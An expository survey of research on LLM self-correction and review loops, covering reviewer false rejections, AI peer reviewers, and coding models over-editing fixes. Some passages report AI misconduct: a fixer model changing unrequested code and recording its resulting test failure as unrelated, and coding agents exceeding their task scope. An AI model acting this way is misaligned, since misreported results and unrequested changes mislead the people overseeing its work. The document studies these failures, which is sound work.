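At the default temperature, 19 abstracts went through a round with no change and then changed again in the last round. The same happened to four abstracts from 2025 at a temperature of zero. So one unchanged round does not prove that a text will stay the same in later rounds. It would if the model were fully deterministic, because the same input would always produce the same output. Liu and colleagues had already noticed that GPT-4's answers could vary a lot at a temperature of zero.

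To check whether the texts had improved, Wu and colleagues also asked another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to compare the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten of the abstracts. It preferred the tenth revision every time and found no loss of technical meaning. But the average conciseness score it gave rose from 4.2 out of 5 for the first revision to 5.0 for the tenth, although most of these texts had barely changed after the first round or two. So large a gain from such small edits casts some doubt on the scores, which no human expert checked.

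The prompt also did a lot to keep the edits small. It told GPT-5.5 to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal, to revise only for a genuine improvement and to avoid needless paraphrase. An author model given a fresh list of findings doesn't have the same permission to leave the text alone, and in Shrivastava's experiment the reviewer still judged the text unsatisfactory after it had more or less settled. The relaxation study is good evidence that a strong model can stop making changes to a short text, but it can't show that a reviewer will stop raising objections.

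### Unequal questions

The assumption most likely to fail is that the average rates stay constant. Some mistakes are much easier to repair than others, so the average repair rate should fall once a loop has repaired the easy ones.

Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers and never spoils a right one. In each round, it has a 60 per cent chance of repairing each of 50 wrong answers and no chance of repairing the other 50. On average, the first round repairs 30 of the 100 answers, a rate of 30 per cent. The second round repairs 12 of the remaining 70, but a formula that assumes a constant repair rate predicts 21. The formula also predicts that the model will eventually repair all 100, although it can repair at most 50.

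Yang and colleagues found that both rates stayed nearly constant for Llama3-8B over several rounds, which supports the assumption for one model. Their test with different starting accuracies adds less support than it might seem to, because if each question settles at its own level, the overall average ends up in the same place wherever it starts, even when the questions have very different rates.

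Other results suggest that some questions are harder to correct than others. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) followed three models over three rounds. DeepSeek's correction rate levelled off at 20 per cent after the first round, while GPT-3.5's and Claude's kept rising, to 68 and 61 per cent. If these figures are cumulative, repairing 20 per cent of the remaining errors each round would have taken DeepSeek to 36 per cent after two rounds and 49 after three. The paper proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. Calculation slips made up 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors and only 22 per cent of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's other errors lay more in how it set up the problem. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which tested code-repair loops with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, likewise found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task.

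Reitich measured how much differences in question difficulty can distort a prediction. One model solved arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's worked solution. Average rates from one sample predicted accuracy on a similar sample to within 0.8 points. When the new problems all had the same complexity, the average error grew to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level of complexity cut it to about 3.8. A developer who measures the rates on a mixed benchmark and then runs the loop mainly on hard problems could therefore get a very inaccurate prediction.

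In *MarkovScale*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by estimating the two rates and the chance of a right first answer separately for each question, using small networks trained on earlier runs. The system skips revision when the first answer looks likely enough to be right. They report better results than competing methods across three models and five benchmarks. But their rule adds an allowance for error to the settled level before comparing it with the first answer's chance of being right, so it permits revision in some cases where the formula predicts a loss of accuracy.

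Unequal questions could also mean that most answers are stable while the same few borderline ones keep switching between right and wrong. That would make the switching a smaller problem than the worked example suggests.

### Memory and changing reviews

The formula also assumes that each revision depends only on the current answer. Yang and colleagues ensured this by giving the model its latest answer and nothing from earlier rounds. Self-Refine instead gives the model a growing record of drafts and comments, which might help or confuse it. Either effect would make the rates change from round to round.

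Reitich tested whether knowing that an answer is right or wrong is enough to predict the result of the next step. Mistral answered a set of problems, then answered them again after seeing a solution by Llama 3.2. Qwen 2.5 then checked and corrected the result. Combining the rates for the two steps gave roughly the right totals. Within each of three samples of 600 problems, the average discrepancy in the probabilities was between 2 and 6 percentage points, though it reached 13 in one group. The history mattered somewhat, but ignoring it did not badly distort the predictions over two steps. Such errors could build up more over ten rounds.

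The assumption of a constant retention rate is even harder to defend in an author-reviewer loop, because the author gets new criticism every round. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it had only the task and its own program, and 100 of them when it also had material written by Mistral, so the retention rate fell from 92 to 72 per cent. If one extra document can change the rate that much, there is little reason to expect it to stay constant when every review is different.

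The eight models that Yang and colleagues tested are also now old. Zhang included newer ones but ran only one round, which is enough to measure the rates but not to show whether they stay the same in later rounds. For a loop with a separate reviewer, the formula is most useful for checking whether the next round is likely to help, using rates measured on that loop and updated as it continues.

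## The case that reviewers find faults because they are asked to

A third explanation of the damage is that reviewers told to look for faults report them even when the work has none. A reviewer's instructions usually stay the same every round, and they usually tell it to look for faults. Liu and colleagues traced harm to the "find problems" wording, which hints at this explanation, but they measured answers after both a review and a revision. Testing the reviewer alone requires giving it correct work and counting how often it rejects that work.

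### Three ways to ask for a verdict

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen ran this test on more than 700 programming tasks. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises, and QuixBugs, a small set of algorithms with known bugs. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one, so the researchers could count both the correct programs that the reviewer rejected and the buggy ones it accepted.

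Five models judged each program against its description, without running it. The shortest prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. A second prompt also asked for a brief reason. A third asked for a verdict and then, if the verdict was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table shows the error rates on HumanEval as percentages.

| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only | Verdict and reason | Verdict, reason and fix | Buggy code accepted: verdict only | Verdict and reason | Verdict, reason and fix |
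|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion) | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 4.9 |

Even with the shortest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. The longest prompt produced more false rejections than the shortest for all five models on all three benchmarks. Asking for a reason more than doubled GPT-4o's false rejections but slightly reduced Gemini's and Mistral's. Adding a request for a fix to that prompt raised false rejections for every model except Llama.

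The prompts asked for the verdict before the reasons, so it is hard to attribute the extra rejections to mistakes in a long explanation. But the model had read the whole prompt before it answered, and two of the three steps applied only if the answer was no, so a model that answered yes had almost nothing left to do.

Jin and Chen had reported the same pattern a year earlier in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025). They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on correct programs only. GPT-4o rejected 47.6 per cent of the HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict, 78.0 per cent when it also gave a reason, and 89.0 per cent when it had to supply a fix as well. The pattern again had exceptions. On MBPP, Claude rejected 43.1 per cent with the shortest prompt and 33.9 per cent when it had to give a reason.

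GPT-4o's rates on the same benchmark are 16 to 21 points higher in the earlier study than in the later one. The direction of the effect therefore seems much more reliable than its size.

Some of these rejections may also be partly justified. The researchers treated the benchmark's own solutions as correct, but a short description can have more than one sensible reading, and a model that chose another reading would have had some reason to reject the program. This ambiguity may help explain why even the shortest prompt led to so many rejections, but it cannot explain why models rejected the same programs, with the same descriptions, more often when the prompt asked for a fix.

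### A lower bar for rejection

One way to understand these results is to suppose that the reviewer scores each program on how likely it is to contain a bug, and rejects those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold rejects more of the buggy programs and more of the correct ones, but doesn't make the reviewer any better at telling them apart.

The error rates allow a rough check of this idea. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments made under uncertainty, separates the position of the bar from the ability to discriminate. It measures the second with a number called d′ ("d-prime"):

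```
d' = z(share of buggy code rejected) − z(share of correct code rejected)
```

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean. A reviewer that rejects buggy and correct programs equally often has a d′ of zero. If a prompt changes only how readily the reviewer rejects programs, d′ should stay the same.

On HumanEval, Gemini's d′ is 2.03 with the shortest prompt and 2.01 with the longest, almost exactly as expected if only its threshold for rejecting a program changed. Mistral's falls from 1.86 to 1.69 and Llama's from 0.77 to 0.55, so these two models became stricter and also slightly worse at discriminating. Claude's rises from 2.61 to 2.86, but that gain depends on it accepting one buggy program instead of four. GPT-4o has no finite value for the longest prompt because it accepted no buggy programs. In most cases, then, asking for reasons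 and a fix made the models more likely to reject programs but not clearly better at telling correct programs from buggy ones.

Whether a lower bar for rejecting programs is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o caught four more buggy programs on HumanEval but also rejected 77 more correct ones. Someone reviewing pacemaker software might accept that trade.

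The trade-off looks worse in a loop where most drafts are already correct. Suppose 900 of 1,000 drafts are correct and GPT-4o reviews them at its HumanEval rates. With the shortest prompt, it rejects about 236 correct drafts and 98 faulty ones, so about 29 per cent of its rejections are justified. With the longest, it rejects about 659 correct drafts and all 100 faulty ones, so only about 13 per cent are justified. The author receives a list of findings with every rejection, even when the draft needed no changes. A reviewer with a low enough bar for reporting faults would also behave like Shrivastava's, which never approved an answer in six rounds.

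### The reasons models give

The researchers sorted the models' reasons for 4,190 false rejections by main complaint. Nearly half (48.2 per cent) were alleged logic errors, often described in general terms and without an input on which the program would fail. Another 14.1 per cent relied on a requirement that the task never stated. Alleged mistakes at a boundary, such as using "less than" where "at most" belongs, made up 13.2 per cent, and misreadings of the task 11.7 per cent. Complaints about style, speed or rounding were rare.

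This affects how the author responds. An author could safely ignore a remark about variable names, or act on it with little risk, but a claim that the algorithm is wrong is harder to ignore, and acting on it changes what the program does.

The explanations did not always match the verdicts. The researchers had GPT-4o compare each explanation with its verdict, without judging the code. GPT-4o's own reviews contained 61 contradictions, and in 93 per cent of them it rejected the program although its explanation read as if the program was fine. Gemini mostly did the opposite, approving code while describing faults in it. The same review could therefore have opposite effects depending on whether a loop uses only the verdict or passes on the explanation.

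A reviewer can be right to reject a program and still mislead its author about the cause. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, they described the symptom accurately in more than 90 per cent of cases, but named the right type of bug in only 38 to 75 per cent, depending on the model and benchmark. In one example, a function meant to count the digits of a number kept looping until the number reached 12, when it should have stopped at 0. The model recognised that the count would be wrong but blamed missing logic instead of the incorrect value. An author who followed this diagnosis might write a new section of code instead of changing one number. GPT-4o did the grading here too, so these percentages depend on its judgment.

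### When several reviewers must agree

Adding reviewers makes false rejection worse if all of them must approve. Suppose each of four reviewers rejects 36 per cent of correct work, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on HumanEval with the longest prompt, and suppose their errors are independent. Each approves a correct draft with probability 0.64, and all four approve it with probability

0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.17

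About five correct drafts in six would therefore go back for a revision they don't need. If the author could resubmit the same draft unchanged, it would take six attempts on average to get four approvals at once. In a real loop the author revises between attempts, and each revision could introduce an error into the correct draft.

Even this estimate depends on a rejection rate that varied between runs. In a second run with the same type of prompt, Claude rejected 46.0 per cent of the correct HumanEval programs, which would lower the chance of four approvals to about 9 per cent.

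The assumption of independence is probably wrong as well, since models learn from similar text and may stumble over the same programs. If the four reviewers always made identical errors, they would approve 64 per cent of correct drafts together, exactly as one reviewer would. Real reviewers presumably fall somewhere between. Suppose every reviewer always rejects a certain 20 per cent of correct drafts, perhaps because the task description is ambiguous, and rejects each of the others independently 20 per cent of the time. The average is still 36 per cent:

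0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.36

All four reviewers now approve 0.80 × 0.80⁴, or about 33 per cent, of correct drafts, which is twice the rate for independent errors. But the drafts in the first group will never pass, however often the reviewers look at them, while under independence every correct draft would eventually pass.

Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of having four reviewers. If the reviewers share a blind spot, a bug that one misses will get past the other three, and four approvals are little better evidence than one.

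### Prompts that rule out an empty list

Some prompts require a fixed number of faults. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, tested ways to make a model's output more consistent for Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment. In one method, the model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it once. The critique prompt casts the model as a "pedantic quality auditor" that must find exactly three inaccuracies, vague statements or missed requirements. The revision prompt then requires it to correct all three.

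Freeman and colleagues fixed the number of findings at three so that the model could not return an empty critique. Their concern was reasonable, since ChatGPT often found nothing wrong with its own mathematics in the Self-Refine experiments. But the instruction also prevents the reviewer from reporting that a draft has no faults, even when that is true. If a draft has one real fault, at least two of the three findings must be false, trivial or repeated, and if it has none, all three must be. The revision prompt does not say that the author may reject any of them.

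When the method was tested, a judge preferred the revised version to the first draft in all ten trials. But every trial used the same task, a three-stage plan for a software project, and GPT-5 was the author, reviewer and judge. Anyone could also find three things to improve in a long plan. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have named three matters of style instead of three real errors, and that the judge's verdicts cannot show which it did.

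The procedure made only one revision, so requiring the reviewer to find three flaws could not prolong it. In a loop that ends only when the reviewer has no more findings, the same prompt would make stopping impossible. A review form with three numbered spaces for weaknesses probably creates milder pressure to find faults, unless it explicitly allows blanks.

### Criticism of scientific papers

Tests can show whether code works. The closest equivalent for criticism of a scientific paper is the opinion of an expert in the same field. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models could read each paper's supplementary files and code and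 search the web.

The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that passed all three tests at the highest level.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
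| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

About one AI criticism in six was wrong or unclear, roughly twice the rate for the best human reviewer of each paper. Yet GPT-5.2 beat that reviewer on the combined measure, and the other two models' scores were not significantly different from the reviewer's. A reviewer told to find faults can evidently find important ones, so a good part of its criticism deserves attention.

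The comparison may slightly favour the models. They could list at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers wrote 8.8 on average and one wrote 72. Kim and colleagues consider the cap a stricter test for the models, but it may have led the models to leave out minor points that a human would include. When two experts rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86 per cent of the time and on its significance only 60 per cent of the time.

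The scientists also left 260 comments on the models' weaknesses. The most common complaint (54 comments) was that a model did not know what was normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert replied that the laboratory, CERN, keeps this information internal and does not expect authors to release it. Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the scope of the paper, much like the invented requirements in the code reviews.

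In another 37 comments, a model reported that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 claimed that a study of air pollution in China had ignored a known bias in climate models, but the paper corrected for it with an equation and several lines of explanation. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to memory, saying that a model with too much to read at once summarises the earlier material and loses details. If they are right, a gentler prompt would not have prevented this error.

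The study did not compare prompts, so it cannot show how many of the false criticisms came from the request to criticise. In a follow-up, Kim and colleagues built an automatic benchmark in which a model applies the experts' three tests. When they let GPT-5.4 make up to 15 criticisms of each paper instead of five, the average number rose from 3.6 to 7.4, and the share that passed rose from 93.8 to 95.5 per cent. This is some evidence that allowing more criticisms need not lower their quality. However, the model was not required to make a certain number of criticisms, and it used only about half of its allowance.

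The AI reviewers also repeated one another more than human reviewers did. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by two different models, about 21 per cent of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3 per cent for two humans. This makes it harder to believe that the AI reviewers are independent, but the figure can't be used in the calculation for four reviewers because most of the shared points were presumably correct.

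### Testing the findings before adding more

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, start from the expert study and argue that the main difficulty has moved from producing criticisms to deciding which ones hold up when checked. They examined reviews by E3, a system designed to find as many issues as possible, and found that on average 16.6 of its 17.3 criticisms per paper had never been confirmed, narrowed or rejected.

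Their own system, EquiReview-R, rechecks the existing list of criticisms before it looks for new ones. For each criticism, it records the alleged fault, its place in the paper, the best evidence for and against it, and what would settle the question. It then keeps, narrows, merges or removes the criticism, but it must keep any serious question it cannot settle. Next, it searches for missed problems, once without seeing the list and once with it. Finally, it decides whether to stop, continue or leave the matter to a person.

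Zhang and colleagues tested this on 271 AI papers they had not used in development. The control, in the middle row of the table, is again E3, which makes about as many model calls as EquiReview-R but has no step for revising its criticisms. "Major overcritique" is the share of papers whose review kept at least one serious criticism that the judges would have removed or substantially narrowed. "Major omission" is the share whose review missed a serious problem or left one unresolved.

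| System | Model calls per paper | Criticisms per paper | Major overcritique | Major omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 8.0 | 17.6 | 15.5% | 14.4% |
| E3 with extra calls | 23.7 | 21.9 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| EquiReview-R | 23.5 | 12.9 | 8.1% | 12.5% |

Extra effort spent on searching added four criticisms per paper and did not reduce overcritique. When part of that effort went to checking instead, overcritique halved and no more problems were missed. A change in the threshold for raising criticisms would not explain this, because it would reduce either overcritique or missed problems at the expense of the other. In a separate test with planted faults, EquiReview-R found 95.8 per cent of them and raised false concerns about 3.3 per cent of the clean versions. The control found 96.7 per cent and raised false concerns about 10.8 per cent.

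EquiReview-R achieved this using only the paper and its own reading of it. This counts against the strongest form of the argument that models cannot check themselves. A model seems to do better when asked whether one specific criticism holds up than when asked what is wrong.

The system makes about three times as many calls per paper as the original E3 reviews did. It returned a decision to stop on only 142 of the 271 papers, and in eight of those it had missed a serious problem or left one unresolved. Three models of the GPT-5.6 family judged the results, with no human experts, and the first two often disagreed about how serious a criticism was. Zhang and colleagues accept that the judges may share errors. They measured only the reviews, so it is not yet known how much damage the better lists would prevent once an author acts on them.

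### Asking for a checklist

A much easier remedy is to change the prompt. Jin and Chen tried a two-phase prompt in which the model first lists everything the requirement obliges the code to do, then marks each obligation as satisfied or not, and gives its verdict last. In a second version, the behavioural comparison, the model describes what the program should do and what it actually does, then compares the two. Neither prompt asks for a fix. The table gives false rejections as percentages.

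| Model and benchmark | Verdict only | Two-phase | Behavioural comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 47.6 | 28.0 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 36.3 | 51.7 | 31.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 40.9 | 32.3 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 33.5 | 30.9 | 37.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HumanEval | 22.0 | 17.1 | 22.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MBPP | 43.1 | 33.9 | 37.3 |

Both prompts are longer than the plain question and demand more reasoning, yet they usually led to fewer false rejections. So length and reasoning cannot explain why a reviewer is too strict. The difference may come from the neutral task, from not asking for a fix, or from putting the verdict after the analysis. The experiment changed all three at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

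The two-phase prompt also backfired for GPT-4o on MBPP, raising false rejections by 15 points. Perhaps a one-line exercise gives the model so little to list that it adds requirements of its own, but nobody has tested this.

The bigger gap in the evidence is that Jin and Chen used only correct programs, so a reviewer that approved everything would have had a perfect score. Some of the improvement may again come from a higher threshold for reporting faults. If so, the reviewers would also miss more bugs in faulty programs, but the study can't show how many.

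### Running the proposed fix

The later study measured both kinds of error and added outside evidence. When a reviewer rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, a filter runs both versions on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. If both pass and behave alike, the correction changed nothing that matters, and the filter overturns the rejection. It also overturns the rejection if the original passes and the correction fails. The rejection stands if the original fails and the correction passes. If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the reviewer judge again, at most twice.

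In the invented example of the averaging function, the filter would have blocked both early changes. The check for an empty list doesn't change the result for any input the task allows, and a test that mixed zeros with other numbers would have exposed the error in the line that removes zeros.

Averaged over the five models, the filter cut false rejections from 54.8 to 16.3 per cent on HumanEval, from 69.0 to 28.9 on MBPP and from 51.0 to 24.0 on QuixBugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate on HumanEval fell from 46.0 to 8.7 per cent. In most cases the reviewers accepted buggy code slightly more often with the filter. Claude's rate of doing so on HumanEval, for example, rose from 1.9 to 3.1 per cent. On QuixBugs, which often has few tests per program, the increase was typically 2.5 points.

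These gains are less impressive because the filter could use the benchmarks' own tests. The correct programs were the benchmarks' own solutions, which should pass those tests. Running the tests and ignoring the reviewer would have cleared nearly all of the correct programs, whereas the filter left 16.3 per cent uncleared on HumanEval. The filter would be most useful where a developer has no such tests and must rely on the ones a model writes, but *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* doesn't report how well it works then.

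## The case that authors change more than the review requires

Even when every finding in a review is true, the author can break working code by changing more than is needed to fix the fault. In this explanation, the harm comes from the revision, whereas Kamoi and colleagues attributed most of it to the review in their survey.

### A request for tests

The clearest cases come from Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026). Imbue, which makes tools for coding agents, split the author's role between an implementer, which wrote the code, and a fixer, which acted on a reviewer's comments. All three worked in separate sessions and did not see one another's conversations. The tasks, taken from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, were changes to two existing software projects, the IT automation tool Ansible and the web browser qutebrowser.

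In one qutebrowser task, the program misread colours whose hue was written as a percentage. Claude Opus fixed the bug and passed every test. The reviewer reasonably asked for new tests, because the patch had added none. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model acting as the fixer, wrote them, but it also rewrote the code that rounds colour values, which nobody had asked for. The new rounding made an existing test fail. This gave the loop outside evidence of the error, but Sonnet recorded the failure as unrelated to its changes and handed in the code.

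Across all tasks, review and revision did not change the average score by a statistically significant amount. More than 70 per cent of trials ended with the score they started with, though some revisions in those trials fixed faults that the benchmark's tests did not cover.

Imbue then put 15 patches that already passed every test through review. The reviewer reported findings on eight. Six of these were requests for more tests and two concerned actual or possible errors, so most were unlike the false bug reports that Jin and Chen collected. After revision, one of the 15 patches had got worse, which gives a retention rate of 93 per cent, but with so few patches the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 68 to nearly 100 per cent.

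### Longer reviews and larger changes

The experiment also used a second reviewer, Claude Code Review, which adds a long explanation to each comment. Imbue gave the fixers either the full text, which was more than 6,000 characters, or a summary of fewer than 1,000, and counted the lines they changed in 64 trials on 16 tasks.

| Fixer | Review text | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
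| Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
| Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |

A few very large revisions account for much of Sonnet's average. If each combination ran once per task, leaving out Sonnet's largest revision of each kind lowers the averages from 46 to about 26 and from 19 to about 10. Sonnet still changed more than twice as many lines with the full text.

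One of the large revisions did serious damage. Opus had reorganised the code that connects Ansible to SELinux, a Linux security system, and passed 16 of 17 tests. The review reported a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. Given the summary, Sonnet dealt with all three in four lines, and the score stayed at 16. Given the full text, it restructured the connection across eight files, changing 113 lines, and the score fell to 8. All nine tests of the new work failed, so the eight passes must be the eight older tests. One of those had failed before, so anyone who ran only the older tests would have seen an improvement from seven passes to eight.

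Imbue thinks the long explanation gave Sonnet enough material to invent its own solution and get it wrong. The line counts fit this, but 16 tasks from two projects, with fixers from a single company, are not much to generalise from.

Imbue also has an interest in the result. The reviewer in both the colour case and the test of 15 patches was *Vet*, Imbue's open-source tool, and Imbue also offers Sculptor, a workspace for coding agents. Both are free, but advice to review code more often and to invest in a better fixer suits a company that makes a reviewer. On the other hand, Imbue reports that a review by its own tool led to a broken program, which does little to promote the tool.

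### Permission to skip a finding

Imbue originally told the fixer to fix the issues in the review. It also tried softer prompts, such as telling the fixer to act only when it was confident that the fix was correct, or to decide whether it could fix each issue without breaking anything and skip any it was unsure about. All the softer prompts reduced Sonnet's excess changes and eliminated its worst regressions, while Opus behaved much as before. The exact wording made little difference as long as the fixer was allowed to leave issues unfixed.

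Permission to skip would clearly help with the memory leak, a difficult problem that Sonnet could have left to a person. It is less obvious how it would have saved the colour parser, since Sonnet had good reason to be confident that it could write a few tests. Perhaps the permission makes the model more cautious about everything it changes.

A cautious fixer may also leave real faults in place. In another Ansible task, every combination of fixer and review text repaired a real error and raised the score from 22 to 23 out of 23. *TDAD* (2026) measured a similar trade-off with a coding agent. When the agent received a map of the tests its changes might affect, it submitted an empty patch in 26 per cent of tasks instead of 14, and solved 29 per cent instead of 31.

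### Measuring edits against a known fix

Counting excess changes requires knowing how small the fix could have been. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, arranged this by working backwards. They took 400 short Python functions that worked, put one or two small bugs in each, and asked models to repair them. Undoing the planted bugs gives a known minimal fix, which in half the tasks changes a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark). They measure over-editing in working repairs like this:

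```
excess = d(model's repair, buggy code) − d(minimal fix, buggy code)
```

Here d is the measure of edit size that Wu and colleagues used for abstracts, counted in tokens instead of characters. Suppose a buggy function has 100 tokens and the minimal fix replaces one, so d is 0.01. If a model makes the same replacement and adds 25 tokens, it has changed 26 out of 125, so d is 0.208. Its excess over the minimal fix is 0.198, which is about average for the models tested.

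Some repairs were much larger. To fix a function that needed only one line changed, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including new input checks and handling for missing values. Both versions passed the same five tests.

Zhu and colleagues checked the measure against human judgment. Three developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs and judged which repair in each pair was easier to review. Where a majority had a preference, it was for the repair with less excess in about 95 per cent of pairs. In a separate check of 100 repairs with high excess, 79 had unnecessary edits and 17 had a legitimate alternative fix. The known fix is therefore a useful reference point, but a model can depart from it for good reason.

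GPT-5.5 sorted the 530 most over-edited repairs from five models by type. In 64 per cent, the repair added broad checks or fallbacks, like the check for an empty list in the invented averaging function. In 63 per cent, it solved the task again instead of patching the code. About 35 per cent changed the function's outputs or side effects in ways the tests did not catch, though models asked to label the same repairs agreed only moderately on this category.

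*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also plants bugs in working programs, but it calculates two percentages. Precision is the share of a model's changed lines that were needed, with an allowance of two extra lines per bug. Recall is the share of bugs the model fixed. A model that corrects one faulty line and needlessly rewrites nine others has a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 10 per cent.

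The main test set contains 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs. All nine models had instructions to make minimal edits.

| Model | Programs passing all tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder (480 billion parameters) | 70.3% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
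| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |

DeepSeek had the highest pass rate of the nine models, but fewer than half of the lines it changed were necessary. The test set exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it leaves out programs that at least seven of the models repaired perfectly. With those included, DeepSeek's precision was 56.0 per cent and GPT-5.1-Codex's was 50.3 per cent.

A program can still work after a low-precision repair, but the benchmark's researchers also examined failed repairs that contained some correct edits. In 39 per cent of these, the model had fixed every planted bug and introduced a new one.

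### Instructions to preserve code

The simplest remedy is to ask for smaller changes. Zhu and colleagues asked each model to fix the function, then repeated the request with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added at the end.

| Model | Pass rate, plain request | Pass rate, with clause | Excess, plain request | Excess, with clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 93.0% | 0.075 | 0.059 |
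| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 87.7% | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 83.3% | 0.299 | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 81.0% | 0.395 | 0.226 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 82.0% | 78.2% | 0.232 | 0.171 |

Across 50 combinations of model and settings, average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and the pass rate rose from 81.5 to 83.7 per cent. Part of the gain in accuracy may be specific to this test, because the clause implies that most of the function is correct. That was always true here, but the clause could mislead an author whose draft needs a large repair.

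Asking for small changes sometimes reduced accuracy. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4 to make minimal changes when repairing code in Verilog, a hardware design language. The share of repairs that were both correct and no larger than the reference fix rose from 2.3 to 22.1 per cent, but the share that were correct, whatever their size, fell from 69.5 to 56.0 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on both measures.

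The instruction may also have less effect on larger projects. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) reports that earlier research found it barely helped there. A system that allows edits only within a marked passage prevents changes elsewhere even if the model ignores such an instruction.

Explicit limits seem to help keep an agent within its task as well as keep its edits small. Qu (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, compared prompts that stated what the agent was permitted to do with prompts that didn't. Claude Code went beyond its task in 0 per cent of runs with the statement and 17.1 per cent without it.

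### Repeated attempts with test results

Giving the author more attempts does not make its edits more precise. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* gave models 500 programs to debug and let them revise a failed repair up to three times, stopping once the tests passed. In one version the models saw only their earlier attempts, and in another they also saw the tests and error messages. The models repaired more programs in both versions, but precision mostly stayed the same or fell, and it was often lower when they could see the test results. Even Claude Code, a coding agent that could run the tests, reached only about 50 per cent precision.

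Outside evidence therefore protects against errors better than it protects against unnecessary changes. A test can show that a program is broken, but it gives an author no reason to undo an unnecessary change that passes.

### Training for small repairs

Training may be one cause of the habit. Reinforcement learning gives a model a numerical reward for each attempt at a task and makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward depends only on passing the tests, a complete rewrite gets the same reward as a one-word correction. Ke and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model this way and another with a reward that also penalised large edits. The table shows the percentage of repairs that were correct and the percentage that were both correct and no larger than the reference fix.

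| Reward in training | Python, correct | Python, correct and small | Verilog, correct | Verilog, correct and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 86.3 | 60.7 | 57.4 | 36.7 |
| Correctness only | 89.8 | 47.4 | 68.4 | 8.5 |
| Correctness and small edits | 91.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 | 68.1 |

Rewarding correctness alone produced more working repairs but far fewer small ones. The second reward reversed this without any loss of accuracy.

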